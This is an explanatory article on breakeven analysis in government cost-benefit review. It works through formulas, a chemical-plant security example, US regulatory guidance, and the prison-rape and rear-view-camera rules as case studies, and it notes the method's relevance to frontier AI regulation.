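# Breakeven analysis of rules against catastrophic harms, and its use for frontier AI regulation

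## How governments compare the costs and benefits of a rule

Breakeven analysis is a way of judging a rule when officials can estimate its costs but not its benefits. The analyst works out how large the benefit would have to be to equal the cost, then considers whether a benefit of that size is believable. US government guidance also calls this method threshold analysis. Agencies have used it mostly for rules against rare and severe harms, such as terrorist attacks and financial crises. It is now also relevant to frontier AI rules, which are laws and regulations aimed at the developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models. Governments use it as a fallback within the cost-benefit analysis they carry out before they regulate.

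Suppose a government is considering a rule that would require 100 chemical plants to install systems to stop intruders from releasing toxic gas. Engineers estimate that the equipment would cost $6 million per plant, plus $400,000 a year to run, for a total of $600 million at the start and $40 million in each of the next ten years. Nobody can confidently estimate how many attacks the systems would prevent. No one has ever attacked one of these plants, which may mean that the danger is small or only that an attack has not happened yet. An official must therefore decide whether to issue the rule without a reliable estimate of its benefits.

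### The analysis and its reviewers

In the United States, an agency sets out the expected costs and benefits of a rule in a regulatory impact analysis. Britain and the European Commission call this document an impact assessment. The Congressional Research Service's *Cost-Benefit Analysis in Federal Agency Rulemaking* (2024) treats the comparison of costs with benefits as only one part of it. The document may also contain a cost-effectiveness analysis, which gives the cost per unit of result without putting a dollar value on the result, and a distributional analysis of who gains and who bears the costs. An agency quantifies an effect when it puts a number on it, such as deaths averted, and monetizes it when it converts that number into dollars. The agency describes in words the effects it can neither quantify nor monetize.

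The duty to write such an analysis comes mainly from Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton issued to agencies in 1993 and which remains in force. The White House had demanded cost-benefit analysis since the early 1980s (Leiserson 2026, *Reforming regulation*). President Reagan's 1981 order barred rules unless their benefits outweighed their costs. Clinton's order requires that the benefits "justify" the costs, and its drafters acknowledged that some of both are hard to quantify. This change matters for rules against catastrophes because an official may judge that a benefit justifies the expense even when it has no dollar figure and so cannot be shown to outweigh the costs.

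The 1993 order requires agencies to assess the costs and benefits of every "significant" rule. For the largest rules, they must also compare the rule with reasonably feasible alternatives, quantify the effects "to the extent feasible", and make the analysis public once the rule appears. The threshold for this fuller analysis was originally an annual effect on the economy of $100 million. In April 2023 President Biden's Executive Order 14094 raised it to $200 million, with an adjustment every three years, and the Congressional Research Service's briefing of October 2024 gives that now outdated figure. President Trump then revoked Biden's order, as the Economic Policy Institute's *Rescind EO 14094 Modernizing Regulatory Review* records. OIRA's *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026), the government's own list of rules under review, gives the current threshold as $100 million or more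 a year.

A rule's "effect" includes benefits and government payments as well as costs. A rule can also qualify without reaching the dollar figure if it would materially harm a sector of the economy, public health or safety, or state and local governments. In July 2026 the list marked the yearly update of Medicare's hospital payment rates as economically significant, but not a Commerce Department rule titled "Critical Technologies Controls". Both rules went through review, though only the Medicare update needed the full analysis. The chemical plant rule, at $640 million in its first year, would need it too.

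The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) keeps that list because it reviews agencies' draft rules. It is a small office within the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the part of the White House that prepares the president's budget. An agency sends OIRA its draft of a significant rule, with the analysis, before publishing the proposal and again before publishing the final version. OIRA's staff can question the numbers, circulate the draft to other agencies or return it, and in practice an agency needs OIRA's clearance to publish. Until 2025, this review did not cover independent regulatory agencies, such as the Federal Communications Commission, which Congress designed to be partly insulated from the president's control. Executive Order 14215 of February 2025 extended the review to them, and OMB's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025)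 explains how they are to comply.

Cost-benefit analysis seldom determines on its own whether an agency issues a rule. The Congressional Research Service describes it as one of several inputs, alongside the statute's requirements and the administration's priorities. An agency with no figure for a rule's benefits may therefore still issue it, if the law allows and OIRA clears it.

### Net benefits, baseline and time

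The analysis aims to estimate net benefits, meaning total benefits minus total costs to society as a whole. Payments from one party to another cancel out, because one side's loss is the other side's gain. Leiserson thinks this convention does not suit tax and welfare rules, and gives the example of measures that the US Treasury announced in 2024 against a tax avoidance strategy among large partnerships. The Treasury expected them to raise over $100 billion in a decade. When the Trump administration moved to reverse one part of the package, the only economic effect its analysis found was that businesses would save $163 million in compliance costs. It did not count the lost tax revenue. By Leiserson's count, such transfer rules made up roughly half of the rules subject to OIRA review between 2002 and 2023. Penalties are treated the same way, so a fine for breaking a safety rule is a transfer,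 while the staff time a company spends on complying is a cost.

Agencies measure costs and benefits against a baseline, which is what would happen without the rule, including precautions that firms already take. Suppose that insurers have already persuaded 40 of the 100 chemical plants to install the equipment. The rule then causes only 60 installations, and its starting cost falls from $600 million to $360 million. Its benefits fall too, since the 40 plants would have been safer anyway. Counting all 100 plants for costs and only 60 for benefits would be an error, as would the reverse. The baseline is a forecast, and it can be as contestable as any other part of the analysis when firms' voluntary precautions are changing quickly.

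Because costs and benefits fall in different years, analysts discount them: they shrink future sums to what they are worth today. With a yearly discount rate r, a benefit B that arrives in t years has the present value

PV = B / (1 + r)^t

The 2003 guidance that US agencies follow calls for results at two discount rates, 7 percent and 3 percent a year after inflation. The 7 percent rate approximates the return on private investment that a rule may displace, and the 3 percent rate approximates how savers trade present for future consumption. The choice of rate makes a large difference for harms far in the future. Preventing a $1 billion harm that would occur 30 years from now is worth about $412 million today at 3 percent and about $131 million at 7 percent.

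The annualized cost is the same idea run in the other direction, and most of the cost figures in debates about regulation take this form. It restates costs spread unevenly over several years as an equal yearly amount. For a starting cost K spread over n years the formula is

A = K × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Spread over ten years, the chemical plants' initial $600 million comes to about $85 million a year at a 7 percent discount rate and $70 million at 3 percent. Adding the $40 million of annual running costs brings the rule's annualized cost to about $125 million at 7 percent or $110 million at 3 percent. Simply dividing the $600 million by ten and adding the running costs would give $100 million. The difference is the return that the plants' owners forgo by spending the money at the start. A higher discount rate therefore makes a rule that requires spending now for safety later look worse,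 because it both raises the yearly cost and reduces the value of the later benefit.

### The value of a statistical life

If the equipment works, its main benefit is preventing deaths, and agencies put a dollar value on that as well. They use the value of a statistical life, which they derive from what people will pay, or accept in wages, for small changes in their own risk of death. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who headed OIRA from 2009 to 2012, gives an example in which people will pay $90 each to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk of death. Among 100,000 such people, the payments total $9 million and the precaution prevents one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $9 million. US agencies use about $10 million.

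The value of a statistical life is a rate of exchange between money and small risks spread across many people. It is not the price of a particular person's life, or what someone would pay to escape certain death, which might be everything they own. When the risk to each person is small, an agency can use it to add deaths to other losses. For example, if a gas release would kill 200 people, the agency can count the deaths as a loss of about $2 billion and add the damage to property.

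### The versions of Circular A-4

OMB Circular A-4, the manual for regulatory analysis, contains the conventions for these comparisons. OMB issued it on 17 September 2003, building on earlier guidance. John D. Graham, then OIRA's administrator, told agencies in *OMB's Circular No. A-4, New Guidelines for the Conduct of Regulatory Analysis* that it applied to economically significant proposed rules from January 2004 and to final ones from January 2005. The circular remained unchanged for two decades.

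In November 2023 OMB replaced the 2003 Circular A-4. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* lists the main changes: a default discount rate of 2 percent, a recommendation to weight benefits and costs by who receives them, and a global point of view in place of a national one. At 2 percent, a $1 billion harm 30 years away is worth about $552 million today, more than four times its value at 7 percent. The global point of view mattered for any harm that crosses borders, because an analysis under the 2003 text centres on effects on US citizens and residents and reports effects abroad separately. Its main total therefore includes only part of the damage from a disaster that strikes many countries.

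Economists disagreed about the revision, and not simply along party lines. Cordes (2026), one of OMB's eight peer reviewers, recounts his advice in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*. He thought the old 7 percent default was too high, but that the draft's 1.7 percent was falsely precise and probably too low, because it rested on years in which the Federal Reserve had deliberately held interest rates down. He suggested 3 percent, with a low case of 2 percent and a high case of 4 or 5 percent. For comparison he cited the British government's 3.5 percent, which is calculated from assumptions instead of market rates: 1.5 percent for preferring the present as such, plus expected growth of 2 percent multiplied by 1.0, the assumed rate at which extra consumption loses value as people get richer. He also wanted agencies to show who benefits and who bears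 the costs without combining the results into a single weighted total. OMB rounded its rate up to 2 percent and kept the weighting, though it asked for unweighted results as well.

On 31 January 2025 President Trump ordered OMB to revoke the new text and reinstate the 2003 version, in a deregulation order that the Federal Register published as *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025). In February 2026, Cordes still named the 2003 circular as the guiding document. OMB's later notice, *Discount Rates for Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of Federal Programs* (2026), announced new rates, but they belong to a different circular, A-94, and OMB states that they do not apply to regulatory analysis. The rates of 7 and 3 percent therefore still apply.

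### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

The official can use these conventions to fill in most of the analysis for the chemical plants. The rule costs roughly $110 million to $125 million a year, and one release would do at least $2 billion of harm. The yearly benefit is that harm multiplied by how much the equipment lowers the yearly chance of a release, but the official has no basis for estimating that reduction.

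Economists and lawyers, including Sunstein, distinguish three situations by what the decision-maker knows. Under risk, the decision-maker knows the possible outcomes and their probabilities. Road accidents come close, because they happen so often that a safety agency can predict next year's deaths fairly accurately from past records. Under uncertainty, the decision-maker knows the outcomes but not their probabilities. Attacks on chemical plants belong here. Chemists can model the gas cloud and count the people beneath it, but the likelihood of an attack depends on the plans of people the agency has never identified. Under ignorance, the decision-maker knows neither the probabilities nor the full range of outcomes. Rules for new technologies can fall here, and frontier AI rules probably lie somewhere between uncertainty and ignorance, depending on which harm they target.

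Some statisticians reject the distinction between risk and uncertainty. They argue that anyone forced to bet on an attack would name some odds, and that those odds are a probability like any other. This is hard to refute as an account of private choice, but it is less useful to a regulator, which has to publish its number and defend it to people who would have bet differently. The standard tools for handling doubt do not remove this problem. Cordes wanted agencies always to run a sensitivity analysis, which varies the inputs to see how far the result moves, and encouraged Monte Carlo simulation, which draws the inputs thousands of times from assumed distributions. Such a simulation gives a fair picture of the spread of results when the records are good, but when no attack has ever happened, its output mostly reflects the distribution the analyst chose.

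For rules with benefits that an agency cannot quantify, the 2003 circular includes a threshold question about how large those benefits would have to be for the rule to break even. In his peer review, Cordes asked OMB to give agencies worked examples of this question.

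## What a breakeven calculation computes

Under the 2003 Circular A-4, an agency asks how small the value of a rule's unquantified benefits could be, or how large its unquantified costs would have to be, before the rule's net benefits fell to zero. Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US nuclear plants, use nearly the same words in *Evaluation Techniques for Benefits and Costs That Are Difficult to Quantify* and add a simple example. A rule to protect water quality costs $105 million a year and significantly reduces pollution in rivers and streams, but nobody has put a price on the cleaner water. The benefits exceed the costs only if the improvement could reasonably be worth $105 million a year or more.

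In the water example, the breakeven threshold is just the cost restated. The calculation is more useful when the agency knows part of the benefit. It may know how many people a rule would help but not what the help is worth to them. *The Limits of Quantification* (Sunstein 2014) gives the example of a rule that lets people in wheelchairs use public bathrooms without assistance. An agency that could count the visits could divide the cost by that number and ask whether each independent visit is worth that much. For disasters, the agency can usually estimate the damage from one event but not how often the event would happen or how often the rule would stop it.

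### The formula

Suppose the official from the chemical plant example is now considering a cheaper measure. Instead of installing equipment, each of the 100 plants would have to pay $200,000 a year for extra guards around its gas tanks, for a total yearly cost, C, of $20 million. A release would kill 200 people, so at $10 million per statistical life the loss, L, is $2 billion, leaving property damage aside. Suppose also that the baseline probability, p, is 2 percent, meaning that without the rule there is a 2 percent chance each year that someone releases the gas at one of the plants. The official has no good evidence for this figure, but needs one to see how much the result depends on it.

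The expected yearly loss without the rule is p × L, or $40 million. In most years the actual loss would be zero, and about once in 50 years it would be $2 billion. If the guards remove a share r of the baseline probability, the chance of a release falls from p to p × (1 − r), and the expected yearly loss falls by r × p × L. The rule breaks even when that saving equals the cost:

r × p × L = C

With these figures, r × $40 million = $20 million, so r is 0.5. The guards have to prevent half of the releases that would otherwise happen.

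The equation assumes that every release does the same damage and that the guards change only the chance of a release. If the guards also raised the alarm sooner, fewer people would die in the releases that still happened, and the analyst would have to compare the expected loss before and after. Suppose the chance fell from 2 percent to 1.5 percent and the loss per release from $2 billion to $1.6 billion. The expected loss would fall from $40 million to $24 million, a saving of $16 million. Counting only the lower chance would give $10 million. The equation also treats a 1 percent chance of losing $2 billion as equal to a certain loss of $20 million. People who buy insurance pay extra to avoid a small chance of a large loss, so a public that feels the same way about disasters would accept a lower threshold.

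### Solving for each unknown

Analysts can rearrange the equation to find whichever quantity they know least about.

| Unknown | Formula | Result for the guard rule |
|---|---|---|
| Loss per event | C / (r × p) | $4 billion, if the guards stop a quarter of releases |
| Baseline probability | C / (r × L) | 1.25 percent a year, if the guards stop 80 percent of releases |
| Absolute risk reduction | C / L | 1 percentage point a year |
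| Years per averted event | L / C | 100 years |
| Relative risk reduction | C / (p × L) | 50 percent |

The absolute risk reduction is the number of percentage points by which the rule lowers the yearly probability. The relative risk reduction, r, is the share of the baseline probability that the rule removes.

The figure for years per averted event describes the releases the guard rule has to avert, not the ones that still happen. In this example both happen to be about one per century, because a 2 percent yearly chance means about two releases a century and the rule has to avert one of them. If the baseline were 4 percent, there would be about four releases a century, and the rule would still have to avert only one.

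If a rule's benefit is lives saved, an analyst can also state the threshold in deaths prevented. The guards cost $20 million a year and the value of a statistical life is $10 million, so they have to prevent two deaths a year on average. This is equivalent to preventing one release every 100 years that would kill 200 people. Deaths per year is a natural unit for road safety, where people die every year and an agency can compare the threshold with its records. For a disaster that has never happened, two deaths a year is an average over many years with no deaths and a rare year with many.

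All of these results depend on how the analyst values the loss. The European Commission's *'Better regulation' toolbox 2025* (2025), the manual for its impact assessments, cites OECD work that puts the value of a statistical life at around €3.5 million. At that value, 200 deaths are a loss of €700 million. To break even, a €20 million guard rule against the same release would have to cut the yearly probability by about 2.9 percentage points, or avert one release every 35 years. That is impossible with a baseline of 2 percent. The danger and the guards are the same in both cases, and only the value placed on a small risk of death differs.

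### Absolute and relative risk reduction

The absolute threshold, C / L, needs no baseline probability. That makes it attractive for events that have never happened, since the agency can publish it without claiming to know how likely an attack is. But nobody can judge whether a cut of 1 percentage point is believable without some idea of the baseline probability. The table keeps the guard rule's cost and loss fixed and changes only the baseline.

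| Yearly chance of a release without the rule | Expected yearly loss | Share of releases the guards must prevent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | $200 million | 10 percent |
| 4 percent | $80 million | 25 percent |
| 2 percent | $40 million | 50 percent |
| 1 percent | $20 million | 100 percent |
| 0.5 percent | $10 million | 200 percent |

The absolute threshold is 1 percentage point in every row. At a baseline of 10 percent, guards who stopped one attacker in ten would repay their cost. At 1 percent they would have to be perfect, and below that the rule cannot break even however good they are, because no rule can prevent more than all of the releases. In general, a rule that does nothing except prevent one kind of event can break even only if

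C ≤ p × L

If the figures for p and L are right, the expected yearly loss is therefore the most anyone should pay each year to remove the danger completely.

The official can tell that the equipment considered first fails this test without knowing how well it works. Its annualized cost is $110 million to $125 million, so with a $2 billion loss it would need to cut the yearly chance of a release by 5.5 to 6.25 percentage points, roughly three times the whole baseline. Even at the lower cost, it could break even only if the baseline probability were at least 5.5 percent, a release did at least $5.5 billion of damage, or both figures were somewhat higher than the official supposed.

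NRC staff describe a related technique, bounding analysis, which replaces an unknown input with its lowest and highest possible values. For effectiveness, these are 0 and 100 percent. The guard rule's net benefit ranges from a loss of $20 million a year at 0 percent to a gain of $20 million at 100 percent. The staff write that decision-makers can have some confidence in a program if its net benefit is positive across the whole range. A rule whose only benefit is averting a disaster can never pass that test, because at 0 percent effectiveness it has costs but no benefit. The upper bound is more useful here, since it shows that the equipment would lose at least $70 million a year even at 100 percent effectiveness.

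The relative threshold depends heavily on the baseline, so an analyst can make a rule look easy to justify by assuming that the world would be very dangerous without it. An analyst who assumed a worst-case 10 percent chance of a release, for example, would report that the guards need to stop only a tenth of attacks. In its guidelines for economic analysis, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tells analysts to build the baseline from the likely course of events and to avoid an outlier scenario.

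Counting existing precautions on only one side of the calculation has a similar effect. If 40 of the 100 plants already have extra guards, the rule's cost falls to $12 million. An analyst who divided this by the original expected loss of $40 million would conclude that the guards must stop 30 percent of releases. But the rule changes nothing at the 40 guarded plants. If the original risk was spread equally across the plants, the other 60 account for 1.2 percentage points, or $24 million of expected loss a year, so the new guards still have to stop half of the releases there.

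### Other benefits, other costs and timing

Most rules do more than reduce the chance of one event. If some of the other benefits have a money value, the analyst should subtract them from the cost before calculating a threshold. OMB's *Circular No. A-4* (2023), the version that the Trump administration revoked, describes this step for cost-effectiveness analysis: the agency subtracts the benefits it can monetize from the gross cost and works with the net cost, which may be negative. With B for the monetized yearly benefits, the absolute threshold becomes

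(C − B) / L

Suppose the extra guards also prevent $4 million of theft a year. The net cost falls to $16 million, so the guards need to reduce the yearly chance of a release by only 0.8 percentage points, which is 40 percent of the baseline or one averted release every 125 years. If they prevented more than $20 million of theft a year, the rule would pay for itself even if nobody attacked a plant. The value of the 200 lives is already part of L, so subtracting it from C as well would count it twice and make the threshold too low.

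Sunstein gives the example of a 2014 Department of Transportation rule that required rear-view cameras in new vehicles. The projected cost was $546 million to $620 million, but the department could quantify only $265 million to $396 million in benefits. On those estimates, the unquantified benefits had to be worth between $150 million and $355 million for the rule to break even. They included sparing parents the anguish of having killed their own child and making it easier to park.

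Unquantified costs push the threshold up. In *Regulatory Impact Analysis*, a primer for agencies, OIRA asks them to look for countervailing risks, harms that a rule causes beyond its direct cost. The primer's example is a fuel economy standard that makes light trucks less safe. At the chemical plants, managers might respond to the guard rule by storing less gas and taking more deliveries by road, which would cause more traffic accidents. If those accidents cost $5 million a year, the net cost would be $20 million − $4 million + $5 million, or $21 million, and the threshold would be 1.05 percentage points.

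The formula compares a yearly cost with a yearly benefit. If both stay the same for as long as the rule lasts, discounting shrinks them equally, so the discount rate does not affect the result. The rate does matter when the costs start first. Suppose that plants pay for guards for ten years, but recruiting and training delay any effect on the risk until the sixth year. To break even, the guards would have to cut the yearly chance of a release by about 2.2 percentage points in each of the last five years at a 3 percent discount rate, and by about 2.4 points at 7 percent. Both figures exceed the 2 percent baseline, so the rule could not break even, although it could have if the guards had reduced the risk immediately.

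### Stricter versions and separate provisions

In its primer, OIRA asks agencies to compare their preferred option with at least one stricter and one less strict alternative, and to choose the one with the greatest net benefits. A breakeven threshold for the preferred option alone is not enough for this comparison.

Suppose that a stricter version of the guard rule, with patrols through the night, costs $30 million a year. Taken alone, it must cut the yearly chance of a release by 1.5 percentage points. But the plants could have the basic version for $20 million, so the official should ask what the additional $10 million buys. The answer is the incremental threshold:

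(C₂ − C₁) / L

Here C₁ is the cost of the basic version and C₂ the cost of the stricter one. The night patrols have to remove half a percentage point on top of what the basic guards remove.

The two tests can give different answers. Suppose trials later show that the basic guards cut the probability by 1.4 points and the stricter version cuts it by 1.6, so the basic version passes its threshold of 1 point and the stricter version passes its threshold of 1.5. The basic version produces $28 million of expected benefit a year for $20 million, a net gain of $8 million. The stricter version produces $32 million for $30 million, a net gain of $2 million. The patrols add only 0.2 points but needed to add 0.5, so the stricter rule is worth having only if the basic one is unavailable. An agency that published only the 1.5-point threshold, and showed that the stricter version met it, would have justified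 the worse rule.

A similar problem arises when a rule bundles several requirements, so under the primer, agencies should analyse distinct provisions separately. Suppose the $20 million pays for $12 million of guards and $8 million of security plans that plants must write and file. To break even, the guards must cut the chance of a release by 0.6 points and the plans by 0.4. If the guards cut it by 1.2 points and the plans by 0.1, the bundle exceeds its combined threshold of 1 point, but the official would still do better to drop the plans.

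### Several rules against one event

The limit also applies to several rules taken together. Suppose three agencies each propose a measure against the same gas release: guards at $20 million a year, background checks on plant workers at $15 million, and perimeter cameras at $12 million. Each agency uses the 2 percent baseline. To break even, the guards need to prevent 50 percent of releases, the background checks 37.5 percent and the cameras 30 percent. None of these figures is absurd, but together they come to 117.5 percent. The three rules cannot all repay their costs, because their combined cost of $47 million a year exceeds the $40 million a year that ending the danger altogether would save.

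The conflict shows when each new rule starts from the probability that the earlier ones have left, which is why the EPA includes existing federal, state and local regulations in its baseline. If the guards just break even, they reduce the chance of a release from 2 percent to 1 percent. The background checks then have to remove 0.75 points, or three-quarters of what remains. If they do, the remaining 0.25 percent chance is an expected loss of $5 million a year, so the cameras, which cost $12 million, cannot break even.

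When agencies assess rules in sequence, the results can depend on the order. Had the cameras come first, they would have been assessed against the full baseline and might have passed, and the guards would have failed instead. Comparing all the combinations at once avoids this problem and also handles measures that work only together. If cameras are useless when nobody is there to respond to them, the official should calculate one threshold for cameras and guards combined, which is 1.6 percentage points for $32 million. The limit of p × L applies to any package, because it depends only on the expected loss there is to prevent.

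### How the method differs from related ones

A full cost-benefit estimate requires a figure for every term, including how well the rule works, and produces the rule's net benefit. If trials show that the basic guards stop 70 percent of releases, the net benefit is $8 million a year, and the official can compare it with the gain from any other use of the money. A breakeven calculation produces only the point at which the net benefit would be zero, so it cannot rank options that all seem likely to do better than break even.

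The internal rate of return, which investors use, is a breakeven value for the discount rate, at which a project's discounted benefits equal its discounted costs. NRC staff illustrate its weakness with two projects. One has a net present value of $100,000 and a rate of return of 25 percent, and the other has a net present value of $1 million and a rate of return of 20 percent. Choosing by rate of return would mean taking the smaller gain. Similarly, a very cheap safety measure may clear its breakeven threshold by a wide margin and still do less good than an expensive one that clears its threshold narrowly.

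A sensitivity analysis starts from a central estimate and finds the switch point, the value of an input at which the conclusion changes. British official guidance calls this the switching value. If the central estimate is that the guards stop 70 percent of releases and the switch point is 50 percent, the official can see how far wrong the estimate would have to be to change the conclusion. A breakeven calculation uses the same arithmetic but has no central estimate, so the official knows the threshold but not whether the rule falls above or below it, or by how much.

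Cost-effectiveness analysis requires an estimate of what a rule achieves. If the basic guards cut the yearly probability by 1.4 points, they prevent an average of 2.8 deaths a year at about $7.1 million each. The stricter version prevents 3.2 deaths at about $9.4 million each. Both averages are below the $10 million value of a statistical life, but the last 0.4 deaths cost $25 million each, which is another way of showing that the stricter version fails its incremental threshold. OMB warned in 2023 that choices based on average cost-effectiveness can lead to this mistake, and recommended the incremental comparison. In a breakeven calculation for a disaster, the agency usually has a money value for the loss and solves for the effect it cannot estimate.

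Cost-effectiveness analysis also suits cases where the law already requires the government to act. NRC staff give the example of measures that a court or Congress has ordered, where the remaining question is how to reach the required level of safety efficiently. The European Commission's toolbox describes a simpler version, least cost analysis, for cases where the benefits are fixed and officials only need to find the cheapest way to obtain them. A breakeven threshold would add little in either case, because nobody is asking whether the benefit is worth the cost.

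The precautionary principle is a rule for making decisions, whereas breakeven analysis is a calculation that informs them. In the version of the principle that governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The two are easy to confuse because breakeven analysis also lets an agency act without knowing the probability of harm, but it sets a price above which a precaution is too expensive. Under stronger versions of the principle, a serious enough threat justifies action by itself, so an official could require the $110 million equipment at the chemical plants. An official using breakeven analysis would first have to argue that the baseline risk or the damage was much larger than supposed.

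### How firmly governments recommend it

US guidance has varied in how strongly it recommends threshold, or breakeven, analysis. Under the 2003 circular, agencies should carry one out when unquantified effects are likely to be important. Under the 2023 version, they "may also consider" one. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, this softer wording applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to most final rules only from January 2025. It was in force for less than a year. The NRC's paper is between the two in strength. NRC staff "should also consider including" a threshold analysis where qualitative factors are likely to affect the decision, and should rely on those factors only after trying and failing to develop numbers. Sunstein makes the strongest recommendation, that agencies do a breakeven analysis whenever they cannot quantify, and he proposes ways of judging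 the result.

Governments have also used methods that compare options without a money threshold. The European Commission's toolbox lists multi-criteria decision analysis, in which officials score each option against several criteria, for cases where monetary information is limited. The NRC's staff reviewed several foreign examples. Australia's Civil Aviation Safety Authority tries to establish which unquantified effects people value most, then looks for the best way to achieve them. Norway and Botswana grade the effects of road projects on a scale from four minuses to four pluses, based on the value of what is affected and the size of the change.

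Scores of this kind can show that one road damages a landscape less than another. They are less help with the chemical plant official's question, since two people could agree that the guard rule deserves four pluses for safety and still disagree about whether it is worth $20 million a year. The NRC's staff proposed using scores to supplement the quantified analysis. Each option would receive a score from 0 to 100 on each of several criteria, with published weights, so that readers could substitute their own weights and see whether their conclusion would differ.

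## When a threshold justifies a rule

The official in the chemical plant example knows that the guards must stop half of all releases to repay their cost. To justify adopting or rejecting the rule, the official also needs a reason to believe that guards do or do not stop that many. Two legal scholars disagreed in 2014 about whether agencies can find such a reason when nobody can measure the benefit.

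Sunstein argued in *The Limits of Quantification* that an agency may be able to put a lower or upper bound on a rule's benefit, or compare the benefit with something the government has already valued. If it can do neither, it can publish a conditional justification, which states the assumptions under which the benefits would justify the costs without claiming that those assumptions hold. In *Breaking Bad?*, Farber (2014) objected to each step. He set aside the general debate over cost-benefit analysis and asked whether breakeven analysis leads officials to better decisions than other ways of handling missing numbers. He concluded that the case for it remained unproven.

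### Upper and lower bounds

If a rule costs $200 million a year and its benefits cannot plausibly be worth less than that, the agency can adopt it without knowing their exact value. If the benefits cannot plausibly be worth that much, the agency can drop the rule. Sunstein gives the example of an investor who does not know what rent some apartments will bring but knows that worse ones nearby rent for $900 a month. If the investment would be profitable at $800 a month, the investor can go ahead. He concedes that an agency with a bound like this already knows something about the size of the benefit, so its lack of knowledge is only partial.

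One of his main cases is the national standards against prison rape that the Justice Department issued in 2012, which cost $468.5 million a year. The department did not predict how many assaults the standards would prevent, but it estimated the value of preventing one. Based on a survey of what people would pay to prevent a rape, the value was about $310,000 per victim. Based on compensation in the legal system, it was about $480,000 for adults and $675,000 for juveniles. The department estimated that sexual abuse in all the facilities caused about $51.8 billion in harm a year. It calculated that the standards would break even if they reduced the number of victims by 1,671 a year, less than 1 percent of the total.

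Sunstein thinks this analysis was broadly right but finds two faults in it. He rejects the survey because it asked members of the public what they would pay to prevent other people's rapes, whereas the value of a statistical life is based on what people would pay to reduce their own risk. Surveying prisoners would not help much either, since they have little money, so he prefers the compensation figures. The more important fault is that the department never explained why 1,671 was a reasonable lower bound on what the standards would achieve.

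The dollar values make little difference. Even if the department had overstated the harm tenfold, the standards would have had to remove only about 9 percent of it to break even. The decision therefore depended almost entirely on whether the standards would work. Standards that prison staff ignore prevent nothing, and a threshold below 1 percent is not evidence that staff will follow them, even though most people would probably guess that national standards achieve at least that small a reduction.

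Farber uses the same rule to show that a comfortable margin over the threshold can do harm. Because the draft passed its breakeven test so easily, several commenters asked the department for stricter standards. The department declined, arguing that some states might not fully carry out costlier standards, might ignore them altogether, or might divert money from other vital work. Farber replies that a state that does not carry out the standards does not pay for them either, so costs fall along with benefits. He also found no evidence for the prediction that states would ignore costlier standards altogether. He thinks breakeven analysis made it easier for the department to refuse, because it reduced the decision to a choice between the proposal as drafted and no rule.

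The incremental threshold from the previous section remedies this. The department's own figures imply a cost of about $280,000 per victim spared at the breakeven point. If a stricter version had cost another $100 million a year, the added requirements would have had to spare about 360 more people a year to break even at the same value per victim. The department might still have had doubts about that number, but it would have had to explain them, whereas a threshold for the whole package gave it no reason to consider the question.

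### The rear-view camera rule

The 2014 rule requiring rear-view cameras in new vehicles is a test case for whether an agency can construct a lower bound when it has no estimate to start from. With its 2010 proposal, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) published a threshold of $65 to $79 per vehicle for the unquantified benefits and tentatively concluded that they met it. The final rule described the benefits that the agency could not price but contained no such calculation. Sunstein (2019), in *Rear Visibility and Some Problems for Economic Analysis*, called this "surprising and disappointing" and did the calculation himself.

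He starts from a gap of about $200 million between the rule's monetized costs and benefits. He supposes that easier driving and parking are worth $20 a year to the owner of each car, a figure he calls somewhat arbitrary but offers as a reasonable lower bound. For the 8 million cars that would otherwise lack cameras, this comes to $160 million. He adds research suggesting that parents value a young child's life at $18 million, twice the standard figure at the time. The rule would save about five young children a year, so the extra $9 million per child adds $45 million. The total of $205 million just closes the gap, before counting what it is worth to parents not to have killed their own child.

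This sum depends on the discount rate and the number of cars affected. The $200 million gap is NHTSA's main estimate at a 3 percent discount rate, and at 7 percent the gap is $281 million. The figure of 8 million cars also seems too high. NHTSA expected 73 percent of new vehicles to have cameras by 2018 without the rule. At the 17 million sales a year that Sunstein uses elsewhere in the paper, the remaining 27 percent is about 4.6 million cars. At $20 each, that comes to $92 million, so the rule's benefits would fall well short of its costs even with the allowance for children.

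But the error in the other direction is larger. The $20 is a benefit for one year, whereas NHTSA's costs and benefits cover the lifetime of the vehicles sold. The gap is $44 to $61 per car when divided among 4.6 million cars. An owner who values the camera at $20 a year recovers that within four years, and most cars last much longer. So the rule seems to pass if $20 is close to right.

Sunstein later found some evidence of how much buyers value the cameras. In 2019 he surveyed 403 Americans online about how much money it would take for them to buy a car without one. About 56 percent wanted at least $300, and fewer than 6 percent would have settled for $50 or less. Answers to such questions can exceed what the same people would have paid for the camera, and by 2019 many respondents had grown used to having one. Sunstein counts this familiarity as part of his case, since he thinks buyers did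 not foresee how much they would like the cameras. Even if the survey overstates the value several times over, it supports a lifetime value above $61, but it came five years after the agency had to decide.

As with the prison standards, a stricter version of the camera rule has to justify its added cost. In the 2010 proposal, requiring cameras only on light trucks had a net cost of $237 million to $435 million, and adding passenger cars raised that to between $727 million and $1,084 million. The extension to passenger cars therefore needed about $490 million to $650 million in unquantified benefits to break even. A single threshold per vehicle hides this requirement because it averages trucks and cars together.

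### Biased bounds and ignored tails

Farber accepts that it is easier to bracket a number than to estimate it. Someone who cannot say that a risk is 15 percent may still be confident that it is between 10 and 20 percent. But he objects that agencies turn to breakeven analysis only when they know too little for an estimate, and the same ignorance may make their brackets unreliable. He lists several psychological habits that could distort them. Groups of like-minded officials tend to converge on a view and discourage dissent. People look for evidence that supports what they already believe, expect things to turn out well, and give too little weight to distant losses. An agency that has approved similar projects for years without an accident may also come to treat a small risk as zero.

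Most of these habits would lead officials to underrate a danger and reject worthwhile rules. Confirmation bias can work in either direction, and the camera rule shows how it might favor regulation. In 2009, while running OIRA, Sunstein strongly signaled to NHTSA that his office would be receptive to cameras. Some of his staff objected because mirrors had the lowest net cost. He recalls thinking that benefits nobody could quantify were likely to tip the balance. Ten years later he concluded that they did, using a $20 lower bound he had chosen. He may well be right, but readers would have more reason to trust a bound set by someone who had not already taken a side.

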